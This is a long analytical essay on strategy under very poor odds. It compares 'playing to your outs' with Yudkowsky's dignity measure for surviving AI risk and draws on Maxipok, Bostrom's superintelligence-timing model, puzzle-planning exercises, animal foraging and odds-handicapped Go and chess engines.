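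Yudkowsky's unit doesn't need that defense. He defined dignity by comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so a project is worth one bit if it makes the odds of survival twice what they would have been without it. A forecaster can include the project in the overall estimate, and the person who carries it out still deserves the credit. The rejoinder therefore weakens the comparison with a bankroll but not the unit itself, because a planner who puts survival at 0.1%, with all future work included, has no large run of gains to protect.

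### One choice under three goals

Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. A safe plan raises it to 0.2%. A risky plan prepares for an out that has a 5% chance of coming up. If the out comes up, the chance of survival rises to 10%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.05% because other work was neglected.

| Goal | Safe plan | Risky plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0.20% | 0.55% | Risky |
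| Average change in log odds | +1.0 bit | −0.6 bits | Safe |
| Expected value, if survival is worth 100 and extinction 0 | 0.20 | 0.55 | Risky |
| Expected value, if the safe plan also delays extinction and the delay is worth 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | Safe |

A planner maximising the probability of survival should play to this out if it is more than about 1.5% likely. The same is true of a planner maximising expected value if every losing outcome is equally bad. But if the safe plan adds years even in the worlds where humanity eventually loses, the expected-value planner should choose it when those years are worth more than about 0.35% as much as survival.

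If the goal is to maximise average log odds, the out would have to be about 26% likely to justify the risky plan. This is a problem for Ladish's view that playing to outs and raising the log odds are the same strategy, because people who used Yudkowsky's unit this way would reject most long shots and collect small, dependable gains.

The two can be reconciled by calculating the overall probability under the risky plan, which is 0.55%, before converting it to log odds. The risky plan is then worth about 2.5 bits and the safe plan 1 bit, so dignity and probability rank the plans the same way. Someone who uses bits to stay motivated would have to take credit for the 2.5 bits when they choose the plan, because if they wait for the outcome, 95% of the time they will have lost a bit despite making the better choice.

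## Theory and ethics: what an out may cost

In Magic, any win is better than any loss, even if the winner sacrificed every creature and finished on 1 life. A reader of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* pointed out that life may not work this way. A drastic or expensive action might be worth a lot of pain if it improved humanity's chance of surviving AI by 2%, but might not be if it improved the chance by 0.02%. Someone whose only goal is to win if possible will take the action in both cases, unless another action has a better chance. The reader thought "play to your outs" discourages people from asking which case they are in.

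Joe_Collman had worried that people would misjudge which out was best. This reader's objection applies even to a planner who gets every probability right, because the best available out may not be good enough to justify its downsides.

### The cost test

When two moves both lose in some situation, a player can ignore that situation when choosing between them, because all losses count the same. This no longer holds if an action hurts people whether or not the out comes up. The action then makes the losing outcomes worse, which is a reason against taking it. With a 1% out, there is a 99% chance that the action will hurt people and achieve nothing.

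Write Δ for the amount by which an action raises the probability of survival, V for how much better survival is than losing, and H for the harm the action does, averaged over all the worlds, including those that are lost anyway. The action is worth taking only if

Δ × V > H.

Suppose a measure would slow medical research so much that 10 million people die who would otherwise have been cured, and that humanity's survival counts as saving eight billion lives. The measure then saves more lives than it loses, on average, only if it raises the chance of survival by more than 0.125 percentage points. A gain of 2 percentage points would save 160 million lives on average, while a gain of 0.02 points would save only 1.6 million.

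Pessimism makes harm look smaller. If everyone will die in ten years, a person who dies today loses ten years of life rather than the forty they might have expected. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. Each early death then takes away 10.3 years on average, and 10 million of them take away 103 million years. Survival would give eight billion people another thirty years each, or 240 billion years, so a plan that causes those deaths breaks even if it raises the chance of survival by about 0.04 percentage points. If the chance is instead 50%, each early death takes away 25 years, and the plan must raise the chance by about 0.1 points to break even. A planner who assumes 1% when the chance is really 50% will therefore count the harm at less than half its real size. A leader may also give the harm less weight because other people will bear it.

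Passing the test is necessary to justify a plan, but it isn't enough. Another plan may do more good for less harm, and many people think some acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

Ladish had dismissed violent plans, saying that most of them are stupid and unlikely to work. The reader replied that the relevant question is whether violent plans are the most likely to succeed when every plan has a very low chance. Ladish was frustrated that people expected him to add a warning at all, and compared such a warning to telling readers to stand up to bullies but remember not to murder anyone.

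Joe_Collman thought the warning mattered because it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. If one destructive plan undoes the work of fifty good ones, a slogan has to inspire more than fifty good plans for each destructive one to do more good than harm. He expected Ladish's post to push most readers in a good direction, but thought a few exceptions could outweigh that benefit. Ladish accepted the concern but answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, though one incompetent group is weak evidence about what a competent one would do.

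### Whether survival outweighs everything

The difference between 2% and 0.02% stops mattering if V is large enough. Suppose survival would lead to a future containing 10¹⁶ lives. A gain of 0.02 percentage points is then worth two trillion lives, and the measure that would kill 10 million people passes the test if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in a billion. Almost any harm to people alive today would also pass, provided it didn't endanger survival.

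*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* opposes this view and traces it to *Astronomical Waste*, an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom has also proposed a rule called Maxipok, under which people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. Maxipok therefore treats the future as a game with two results, an acceptable outcome or an existential catastrophe.

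*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that acceptable futures differ too much in value for maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an acceptable outcome, to work. In its main example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the whole future worth 5% less. Maxipok favours the world government. But if the ordinary future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value is 0.95 with the world government and 0.99 without it.

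The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when humanity does avoid it, then

change in expected value = (new P − old P) × old K + new P × (new K − old K).

The world government gains 0.01 from the first part and loses 0.05 from the second. But the example starts from a 99% chance of survival, and the people in the 2022 debate thought their chance was much lower. An action that raises the chance of survival, P, by one percentage point is worth taking if the share of the future's value it gives up is smaller than 1 − old P/new P.

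| Chance before | Chance after | Largest share of the future's value worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |

A planner whose chance of success really is 1% can accept a much less valuable success to double that chance, so Maxipok is a much better guide at long odds than in Forethought's example. But this trade does great harm if the 1% estimate is wrong. Someone who believes the chance is 1% when it is 50% might give up half the value of the future to gain one percentage point, which is about twenty-five times what that gain is worth.

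Bostrom defended the two-result picture by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A second defence is that value has a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it. The paper replies that even if goodness has a ceiling, suffering probably has no limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously from one another. A third defence is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it count for much. The paper takes no position on this, but notes that different groups may divide space among themselves. If a third of the resources went to the best use, the future would have about a third of its possible value,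 which falls between the two results.

Readers of a shorter version, *Against Maxipok*, defended Bostrom. One objected that he had called Maxipok a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. This reader also thought a weaker claim would be enough to justify Maxipok in many decisions. Most permanent mistakes might leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and would then count as existential catastrophes themselves. Another argued that Maxipok is easier to agree on, since the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but are unlikely to agree on which values should govern it afterwards.

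That last argument is a good practical reason to keep the rule for treaties. It doesn't help someone considering a drastic action alone, who still has to estimate how much worse the action would make the future.

### If the danger never ends

V also depends on what happens after humanity survives the present danger. A game of Magic ends once the player draws the winning card, but humanity may face the same danger again. In the paper *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris has summarized, the philosopher David Thorstad considers a world in which the danger returns every century.

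In the simplest version of the model, every century has the same value and the same extinction risk, r. Surviving the current century secures that century, a 1 − r chance of the next, a (1 − r)² chance of the one after, and so on, for an expected total of 1/r centuries.

At a risk of 20% per century, survival is worth 5 centuries, and halving this century's risk gains 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 centuries. At 2% per century, survival is worth 50 centuries, and halving this century's risk gains 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 centuries. Removing this century's risk completely gains one century in either case. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that survival protects, and the two effects cancel.

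The model assigns less value to an out when a player's odds are very poor. If humanity has a 1% chance of surviving this century and the same chance in every later one, surviving this century is worth only about 1.01 centuries of the world as it is now. An out that raises this century's chance to 2% therefore gains about 0.01 centuries, or one year. A year of the world is still worth a great deal, but it can't justify unlimited harm.

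If surviving this century cut the risk to 0.1% per century from then on, survival would be worth 1,000 centuries, and the same out would gain 10 of them. The out would be about a thousand times as valuable as before, with the same probability. A planner who gives this scenario only a 5% credence should still value the out at about half a century, and nearly all of that value comes from this scenario.

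Some people call the present the time of perils, a dangerous period that will give way to a safer one. As Harris explains, the case that reducing the risk is overwhelmingly important needs this period to last less than 50 centuries and the later risk to be below 1% per century, with each century more valuable than the last. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall. The first is that human wisdom will catch up with human power, but he finds no precise version of this argument compelling. The second, which he thinks is the best, is that richer societies will spend more on safety. But this assumes that consumption drives the risk, when new technology may matter more, and that more safety work would be enough to control it. The third is that people will settle other planets, but this wouldn't protect them well against engineered diseases or misaligned AI.

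One commenter on the summary complained that the paper leaves AI to a footnote, though advanced AI is the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might also prevent wars and plagues, in which case surviving its arrival would remove most of the later risk. Another commenter replied that this was unproven and that a single paper couldn't be expected to refute it. The complaint matters for playing to outs in AI because it concerns the event the players are trying to survive. But they need to argue both that the out would get humanity through this danger and that few comparable dangers would follow.

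### Very small chances of very large gains

If V can be as large as you like, even a tiny probability of achieving it can justify almost any sacrifice. In the earlier example of tickets that save lives, suppose each swap halves the chance of saving anyone but triples the number saved. Each swap then raises the average number of lives saved by half. After twenty swaps, a ticket that was certain to save one person has become a chance of less than one in a million of saving 3.5 billion. The average is now about 3,300 lives, so someone who follows expected value should prefer this ticket to the original.

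The case for following it is that every swap looks like an improvement. Someone who dislikes the final ticket has to name a swap they would refuse or say that a series of improvements can make things worse. Philosophers call the willingness to accept every swap "fanaticism".

You could refuse a swap because extra lives matter less once there are very many of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which a hundred billion people live happily in peace, and reports the intuition that giving up a guarantee of that future for a better one would not be worth a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, however good the better one was. If value has an upper limit, then for any given sacrifice, no prize can justify it when the chance of winning is small enough.

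But with an upper limit, the value of an extra life depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere, so the right choice today could, strangely, depend on ancient societies or distant aliens. The paper also notes that if the universe already contains a huge population, anything humans do changes the total only slightly. A curve is almost a straight line over such a small range, so the upper limit would leave most decisions unchanged.

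You could instead ignore every probability below some cutoff. But then a tiny fall in probability, from just above the cutoff to just below it, makes even the largest prize worthless. The result also depends on how people divide up the work. Suppose 10,000 people contribute equally to an out that raises humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point, so each person adds one in a million. If they all ignore chances below one in 100,000, they all stop contributing, and the one-point gain is lost.

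None of this should trouble someone with a 1% out, since people routinely insure against less likely events. The dispute begins when saving people already alive is no longer enough to justify the work. Suppose each of the 10,000 could certainly save 100 lives by doing something else. A one-in-a-million share of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives, so working on the out is eighty times better, even without counting future generations. The two choices are equal if the group's combined work raises the chance of survival by 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. Below that, the work is worthwhile only if future people count for a lot and tiny probabilities count in full. A planner who hopes to double a 0.001% chance of survival would add only 0.001 percentage points, well below that threshold.

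### An operation for everyone

Bad background odds can also make a dangerous act look reasonable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically. He thinks superintelligence could bring that improvement.

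His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which makes the average remaining life about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

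which is true for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure depends entirely on the ratio of 40 years to 1,400. The average person in Bostrom's model has forty years left, so their choice is closer to that of a healthy person in their thirties considering an operation that kills nineteen patients in twenty and lets the other one live for centuries. Many people would refuse, and Bostrom observes that few would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. A heart patient with six months to live might well accept very bad odds for an operation that would give them another twenty years, even though the ratio is nearly the same.

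He therefore adds versions in which later years count for less. If waiting wouldn't make the technology safer, his discount rate of 3% a year lowers the limit for launching immediately from 97% to about 44%. The limit rises again if life after superintelligence is also much better than life now.

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Suppose the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the optimal wait in the model is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Waiting another year would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but the deaths during that year would roughly cancel the benefit. If research makes no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk, because waiting would achieve nothing. At a 99% risk, the best choice is never to launch.

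These waits are probably too short. The model converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. But the actual rate is about 0.8% of the world's population a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people are not yet old. A short delay would therefore cause roughly a third as many deaths as in the model, though the rate would rise as people aged.

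The same test applies to a pause. If only people alive now count, and each death counts equally, a one-year delay is worth its 62 million deaths when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If survival also secures 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering that probability by one in 100 million is more than enough.

Bostrom leaves those future lives out deliberately. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, and postpones the impersonal analysis. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this single-minded focus very uncharacteristic, since Bostrom's earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reader habryka argued that the person-affecting assumption determines the answer before any modelling begins. He wrote that earlier generations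 who reasoned this way would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a sound view and is worth working out separately. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the far future. Another reader supported him with a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. His argument is stronger, because the model needs the second, stronger assumption. Future generations are so numerous that giving them even a small weight can lengthen the best delay considerably.

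Jan Kulveit objected to the model even as an account of people now alive, because he thought they want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world that doesn't end and that they can understand. He also thought the comparison with surgery hides who decides, since a patient can refuse an operation but here a planner would choose for everyone. Bostrom answered that one can study the trade-offs without saying who should decide.

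Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Killing 96% of people for certain so that the remaining 4% can live for 1,400 years is then acceptable under the model. A patient who accepts a 96% risk of death stands to gain from it personally, whereas most of the eight billion people in this version could only lose.

A reader called cousin_it pointed out that the model omits the possibility that AI might leave many people worse off than dead. If a few powerful people controlled it, they could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose such a life is as bad as a 1,400-year life is good, and launching carries a 10% chance of it. The chance of success would then have to be about 13% to justify a launch, compared with 3% in the original model. A Magic player can't do worse than lose, which is a large part of why desperate moves risk so little in a game.

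Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leads him to advise moving quickly toward the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system and learn fastest. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent.

The comparison with surgery also assumes that the disease has no other treatment. One reader proposed cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, as a way for individuals to gamble on immortality without risking anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He thought there was a decent chance that existing cryonics preserves people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up for it. Research on ageing has been slow, though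 he thought AI might speed it up even before superintelligence. If ordinary medicine gave people another 50 healthy years, the "no launch" side of his first inequality would rise from 40 years to 90, and far fewer people would die during a delay.

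## Experiments with people, animals and game programs that are losing

Someone who plays to their outs has to estimate how likely each out is, often when they badly want one to work. Yudkowsky's warning about comfortable improbabilities is more serious if people also come to believe them. Three independent assumptions that are each 20% likely will all hold only 0.8% of the time, but a planner who thinks each is 70% likely will give the plan a 34% chance, more than forty times too high.

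A planner can act on an assumption without believing it, but Yudkowsky thought people rarely even count the assumptions they have made. He also thought plans in an unfamiliar field do much worse than they look. In his view, a scheme for aligning AI that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed 40% likely to work had no chance. These figures were his own judgement, and he offered no data for them.

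### Planning a puzzle without trial moves

Raemon, a LessWrong writer who runs planning workshops, came across a small test of this while trying out an exercise described in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* (Raemon, 2024). The exercise uses Baba Is You, a video game in which the player pushes objects around a grid, including words that set the rules of the level. People normally solve a level by experimenting, but Raemon's participants had to write out a complete plan first, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. When a level had an unfamiliar feature, he recommended making two or three guesses about how it might work.

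Three young alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Two were new to the game and finished the first couple of levels before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and started near where he had left off. Each studied the level and concluded that it looked basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. They didn't really believe their assumptions, but each put the probability at about 70%, carried out a plan based on the assumption and failed. Each then found a second doubtful assumption, rated it at about 70% because the level again looked unsolvable without it, and failed again. The third round went the same way, so all nine predictions were wrong, although one participant had lowered his estimate to 60% on one of the later attempts.

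If the estimates had been right and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures in a row would have been about 1 in 40,000. The attempts weren't fully independent, since each person was stuck on one level and may have misunderstood it in the same way throughout. But even if each person's three attempts always succeeded or failed together, all three people would fail only 2.7% of the time. The participants were therefore almost certainly overconfident, but we can't tell by how much, because a true success rate of 28% per attempt would still produce nine failures in a row about one time in twenty.

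Their reasoning was partly sound, because a designer made the level to be solvable, so ruling out the familiar routes should make every remaining idea more likely. Suppose a player starts with a 60% credence that some familiar route works, 10% that the solution depends on assumption X, and 30% that it depends on something they haven't thought of. Ruling out the familiar routes raises X from 10% to 25%. For X to reach 70%, the player would have to start with only about 4% on solutions they hadn't thought of. The participants seem to have treated their one idea as nearly the whole list of possible solutions, which is the mistake Joe_Collman warned about with outs. Outside a puzzle, the problem may also have no solution, in which case even the rise to 25% is too large.

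Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results, and some of them were 90% sure of plans that failed. Raemon later repeated the exercise with a group that included people with more experience in AI safety, several of them fairly pessimistic. He thought this group did better overall. One person made a correct plan on the first try, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low chance of working.

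A third member of that group, whom Raemon calls Bob, made three attempts, gave each about a 50% chance of success, and failed all three. He had expected surprises but hadn't anticipated the particular errors he made, and he left unsure whether he believed in long-term planning at all. Three attempts with a 50% chance of success will all fail one time in eight, so his estimates may have been accurate. Still, his experience shows that someone can expect their model to be wrong without knowing where.

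The samples were very small, and there was no comparison group whose levels looked difficult but possible. People are often overconfident about hard puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the 70% came from despair and how much from ordinary overconfidence. The participant who resumed an old game may have stopped there because the level was unusually hard. The second group differed from the first in experience and outlook, and either difference might explain its better results.

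A puzzle also isn't much like a research project. Its designer builds in false leads, which makes it harsher than most real problems. But it has a solution, a small set of parts and a clear signal of success, and Raemon thought puzzles were mostly easier than real science for these reasons. He was struck by hearing people say aloud that a level was impossible without some assumption, then slide into thinking the assumption was probably true. This is good evidence that the habit Yudkowsky described exists, but it doesn't show how common the habit is among people who plan for a living.

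### Working backwards from the win

Raemon's other observations from puzzles also favour Ladish. Baba Is You levels often contain objects that are easy to push around. Moving them seems to open up new options, but many are red herrings that give the player more to do without adding anything needed to win. Raemon found that he often reached the solution faster by starting from the end and asking what had to happen just before it.

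He noticed something similar in games where he builds up production or strength. He would make choices that each gained ten units, then reach a stage where he needed a hundred more to survive. Gaining a hundred would have required quite a different kind of thinking from the kind he had been using to gain ten at a time. On a physics problem, he tried several approaches, built and revised models, and felt productive throughout, but got the wrong answer. His study partner used thought experiments and got the right one.

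These cases are evidence against generic play when it means improving whatever is easiest to improve, but not against general preparation chosen because many solutions would need it. They are also one person's recollections, with no count of the times that working forwards succeeded.

Working backwards can also mislead, as it did the three researchers who made bad assumptions. They asked what would have to be true for the level to be solvable, which is a good way to find a candidate out, but then judged the assumption likely because the solution required it. Raemon said he felt more hopeful about researchers who list the assumptions their work depends on and ask what they would do if those were wrong. In the exercise, a participant who had written down two or three rival assumptions before estimating the probability of any of them would have found it hard to give each one 70%.

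### Birds and people who need a minimum

Biologists have tested whether an animal takes more risks when the safe option won't keep it alive. A small bird in winter must eat enough before dark to survive the night. Suppose it has ten feeding visits left. At one site it always finds two seeds per visit, and at another it finds none or four with equal probability, so both sites average two.

| Seeds needed before dark | Steady site every time | Variable site every time |
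|---|---|---|
| 16 | Always enough | Enough 83% of the time |
| 24 | Never enough | Enough 38% of the time |

A bird that needs 16 seeds should take the steady site, and one that needs 24 should gamble. The second bird does even better if it switches to the steady site once that site can supply the rest. It then gets enough seeds about 55% of the time.

More generally, if the total amount of food follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the animal needs R, then

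P(not enough) = Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. When R is greater than μ, a larger σ makes starvation less likely. When R is smaller, a larger σ makes it more likely. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule. It has the same source as bold play in gambling, since the payoff has only two values, but here the average return is the same for both options and the animal chooses only how much it varies. The animal also doesn't need to identify an out. It only has to prefer a spread of results wide enough to include survival.

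Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam tested the idea in *An Empirical Demonstration of Risk-Sensitive Foraging Preferences* (1980) by offering small songbirds called yellow-eyed juncos a choice between steady and variable amounts of seed. When food came fast enough to meet their needs, the birds tended to prefer the steady option. After a longer fast, when food came too slowly, they tended to prefer the variable one. In a 1990 experiment, Caraco and colleagues produced the same reversal by changing the temperature. The juncos preferred steady amounts at 19°C and variable ones at 1°C, when they burn more energy.

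Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed later evidence in *Triumphs and Trials of the Risk Paradigm* (2013) and found it mixed. Many animals avoid variable amounts of food even when hungry, and prefer variable waiting times even when well fed. The rule explains neither preference. One alternative explanation is that animals perceive amounts and delays roughly in proportion, so the difference between two seeds and none seems bigger than the difference between two and four. The rule's assumptions may also fail in many of these experiments. A junco on a cold night faces something close to a win-or-lose payoff, but a larger animal with several days of fat loses little by ending one afternoon slightly short of food.

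In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2010), Sandeep Mishra and Martin Lalumière found that people tended to choose riskier options when a safer one couldn't meet the need the experimenters had set. So people respond to a requirement roughly as the calculation recommends, at least when they are told what they need and what each option offers. Raemon's participants had neither piece of information. They had trouble judging whether the level was really impossible and whether their proposed escape was real, and subjects in the experiments on risk and need didn't have to make either judgement.

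### Go programs and a shifted target

Game programs are useful for these experiments because a programmer can change one rule for choosing moves and replay the contest thousands of times. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. The player who moves second gets extra points, called komi, as compensation. A weaker player can start with several stones already on the board, which leaves a strong opponent far behind from the first move.

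Many Go programs around 2010 used Monte Carlo tree search. Such a program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position, records how often each possible move leads to a win, and gives more playouts to the moves that are doing well. These programs played badly when they were far behind, even though they maximised their estimated probability of winning, which is the correct goal in a win-or-lose game.

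One reason is noise. Suppose one move wins 50% of the time and a better one wins 55%. If the program plays out 1,000 games for each, the worse move does at least as well only about 1% of the time. When the worse move wins only 1% of the time, the same proportional improvement in the odds raises the chance of winning to about 1.2%. The two moves then average 10 and 12 wins per 1,000 games, and the worse one does at least as well about 36% of the time. Baudiš (2011) blamed this weak signal for the unstable and unreasonable moves that programs chose in extreme positions, including when they were far ahead.

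A second fault is worse for anyone who relies on outs, because the outs the program finds are largely mistakes in its own simulations. When almost every simulated game is lost, the few wins tend to come from positions that the random playouts evaluate wrongly. The program then picks the move with the most such errors, even though any competent opponent can easily prevent the win. A strong human in the same position usually plays patiently and tries to catch up gradually as the opponent makes mistakes.

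Baudiš tested a remedy called dynamic komi, which changes the score that counts as a win inside the simulations. A program that is about 20 points behind might count a loss by fewer than 20 points as a win. About half of the simulated games then count as wins, and the program can tell good moves from bad ones again. The real score stays the same, and the opponent needn't know about the adjustment.

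He tried several versions in Pachi, a program he had written. The simplest gave the program about seven imaginary points for each handicap stone and reduced them steadily to zero over the first 200 moves or so. Another tracked the share of simulated games that counted as wins and moved the target a point at a time to keep that share slightly below half. When Pachi gave its opponent a handicap and so began behind, the adjusting version helped but the fixed schedule didn't. The adjusting version also beat an unmodified Pachi in 54% to 59% of even games, depending on the time allowed.

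When the program was behind, adding more than about 30 imaginary points stopped helping, because it was then evaluating a game too different from the real one. Pachi also stopped using the points near the end, so that it could recognise a lost game and resign. Both limits kept the program's evaluation close to the real game, whereas nothing in the puzzle exercise forced participants to return to the real probability after they had adopted an assumption.

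Wu, Wu and colleagues built on the idea in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017). They trained one neural network to estimate the chance of winning under many values of komi, so that a program could shift its target without needing a separate network for each value. They reported that this helped most in handicap games.

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, uses a more permanent substitute. As *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains, its search gives a win +1 and a loss −1, then adds a smaller term for the final score,

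c × f((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final score difference, x₀ is the average score the network predicts at the start of the search, and b is the width of the board. The function f rises steeply near zero and flattens toward −1 and +1. KataGo's main training run began with c at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The aim was to make the program more useful for handicap games and for analysing games between people.

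The flattening keeps the program from favoring improbable large gains in score. On a 19-by-19 board, with f as the arctangent scaled to lie between −1 and +1, a certain gain of 5 points adds almost four times as much to the score term as a 5% chance of gaining 100 points, though both gains average 5 points. That is sensible if the score is only a guide to which positions are good, but a player who can win only by gaining the 100 points should prefer the 5% chance.

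The win term makes KataGo play for real outs, but only those above a certain probability. Suppose KataGo expects to lose by 20 points. One move guarantees a loss by 10, and another leads to a one-point win with probability p and otherwise to a loss by 20. With c at 0.4, the program should choose the second move only if p is above about 5.6%. A program that maximized only its chance of winning would choose it at any p above zero. A substitute target can therefore make a losing player give up a real 5% chance of winning in order to lose by less, which is the mistake that people who recommend playing to outs complain about.

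Both programs can still benefit from aiming at the score, because in most positions they can estimate it more reliably than a tiny probability of winning. This supports the reader who told Ladish that people can't distinguish two plans with almost no chance of success, but can often tell which is more dignified. Yudkowsky's log odds are a milder substitute for the probability of success, since they rise whenever it does. Baudiš could test his substitutes by playing versions of his program against each other and keeping the one that won, but it is hard to check whether dignity works as a substitute because nobody can replay the development of advanced AI.

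### Chess programs that start without a piece

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. A strong player would normally win easily against an opponent missing a queen or rook, but Leela, an open-source chess program, now often beats masters from such positions. Its developers achieved this by changing how the program models its opponent.

Ordinary search assumes the opponent will find nearly the same replies as the program would. If a program playing without its queen searches deeply on that assumption, it finds a refutation for every trap, so all its moves look lost and it stops setting traps. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this effect by having Leela play without a queen against a fixed opponent and varying the number of positions Leela examined before each move.

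| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, examining more positions improved the program's play up to a point and then made it worse. That point came sooner when the handicap was larger, so the developers had limited the program to about 800 positions when it was missing a queen, 10,000 for a rook and 20,000 for a knight.

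Search-contempt removes the problem by treating the two sides differently. The program searches its own moves in the usual way, but it explores the opponent's replies a fixed number of times and then freezes each reply's share of the search. Suppose that six of the first ten explorations go to a natural capture and four to the correct defence. For the rest of the search, the program gives the capture a 60% chance, even after deeper analysis shows that it loses. Ordinary search would switch almost entirely to the correct defence, and the trap would seem worthless. Joshi reports that the change gained Leela about 150 points against people online on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating system. A 150-point lead corresponds to scoring about 70%.

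*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers also retrained the network itself, using games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. In an unofficial match with 15 minutes per player and 10 extra seconds per move, the new version started without a knight against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and still won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result at similar speeds was by another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won 3, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches against grandmasters.

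More time helped the humans. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, covers a match in which grandmaster Joel Benjamin had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at once. Leela played without one of its knights and lost 3.5 to 4.5. Benjamin won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which gave Leela less to complicate. He later accepted draws from better positions to protect his lead. Leela had used the same version of its approach to beat grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5 to 4.5 in faster games. The program had lost 3 to 7 to David Navara in March 2024, before its developers specialised it for odds.

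In November 2025, nineteen strong players faced the chess program Leela at a club in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes each and 30 extra seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it began without a rook. The players' average rating was 2166, and Leela performed at about 2321, a strong master's level, while moving quickly and playing up to twelve games at a time. This is better evidence than most online results because cash prizes for wins and draws gave the players a reason to try, and the organisers could rule out cheating.

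Everyone who beat Leela in those games had an accuracy of at least 97%, based on a stronger engine's evaluation of their moves. Some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until a serious error by its opponent made the game close, then won through the opponent's further small errors. The five people who beat it simplified into endgames they could win.

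That pattern fits Duke's advice to players who can't list their outs. Leela keeps the position complicated and doesn't depend on one particular blunder. Its outs are the many small errors that a person is likely to make over a long game. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that charts Leela's results by handicap and opponents' ratings, compares playing Leela to playing chess while tired. A reader who had played about fifteen games of ordinary chess beat Leela after nine games when it started without its bishops and knights. They won by trading pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that it was easy to check each one for danger.

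According to the post, its figures probably overstate Leela's strength, because its author tended to win somewhat more often than the charts implied. Challenge matches avoid some of that uncertainty. In early 2026, grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his own computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to achieve a winning score over 30 consecutive fast games. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight.

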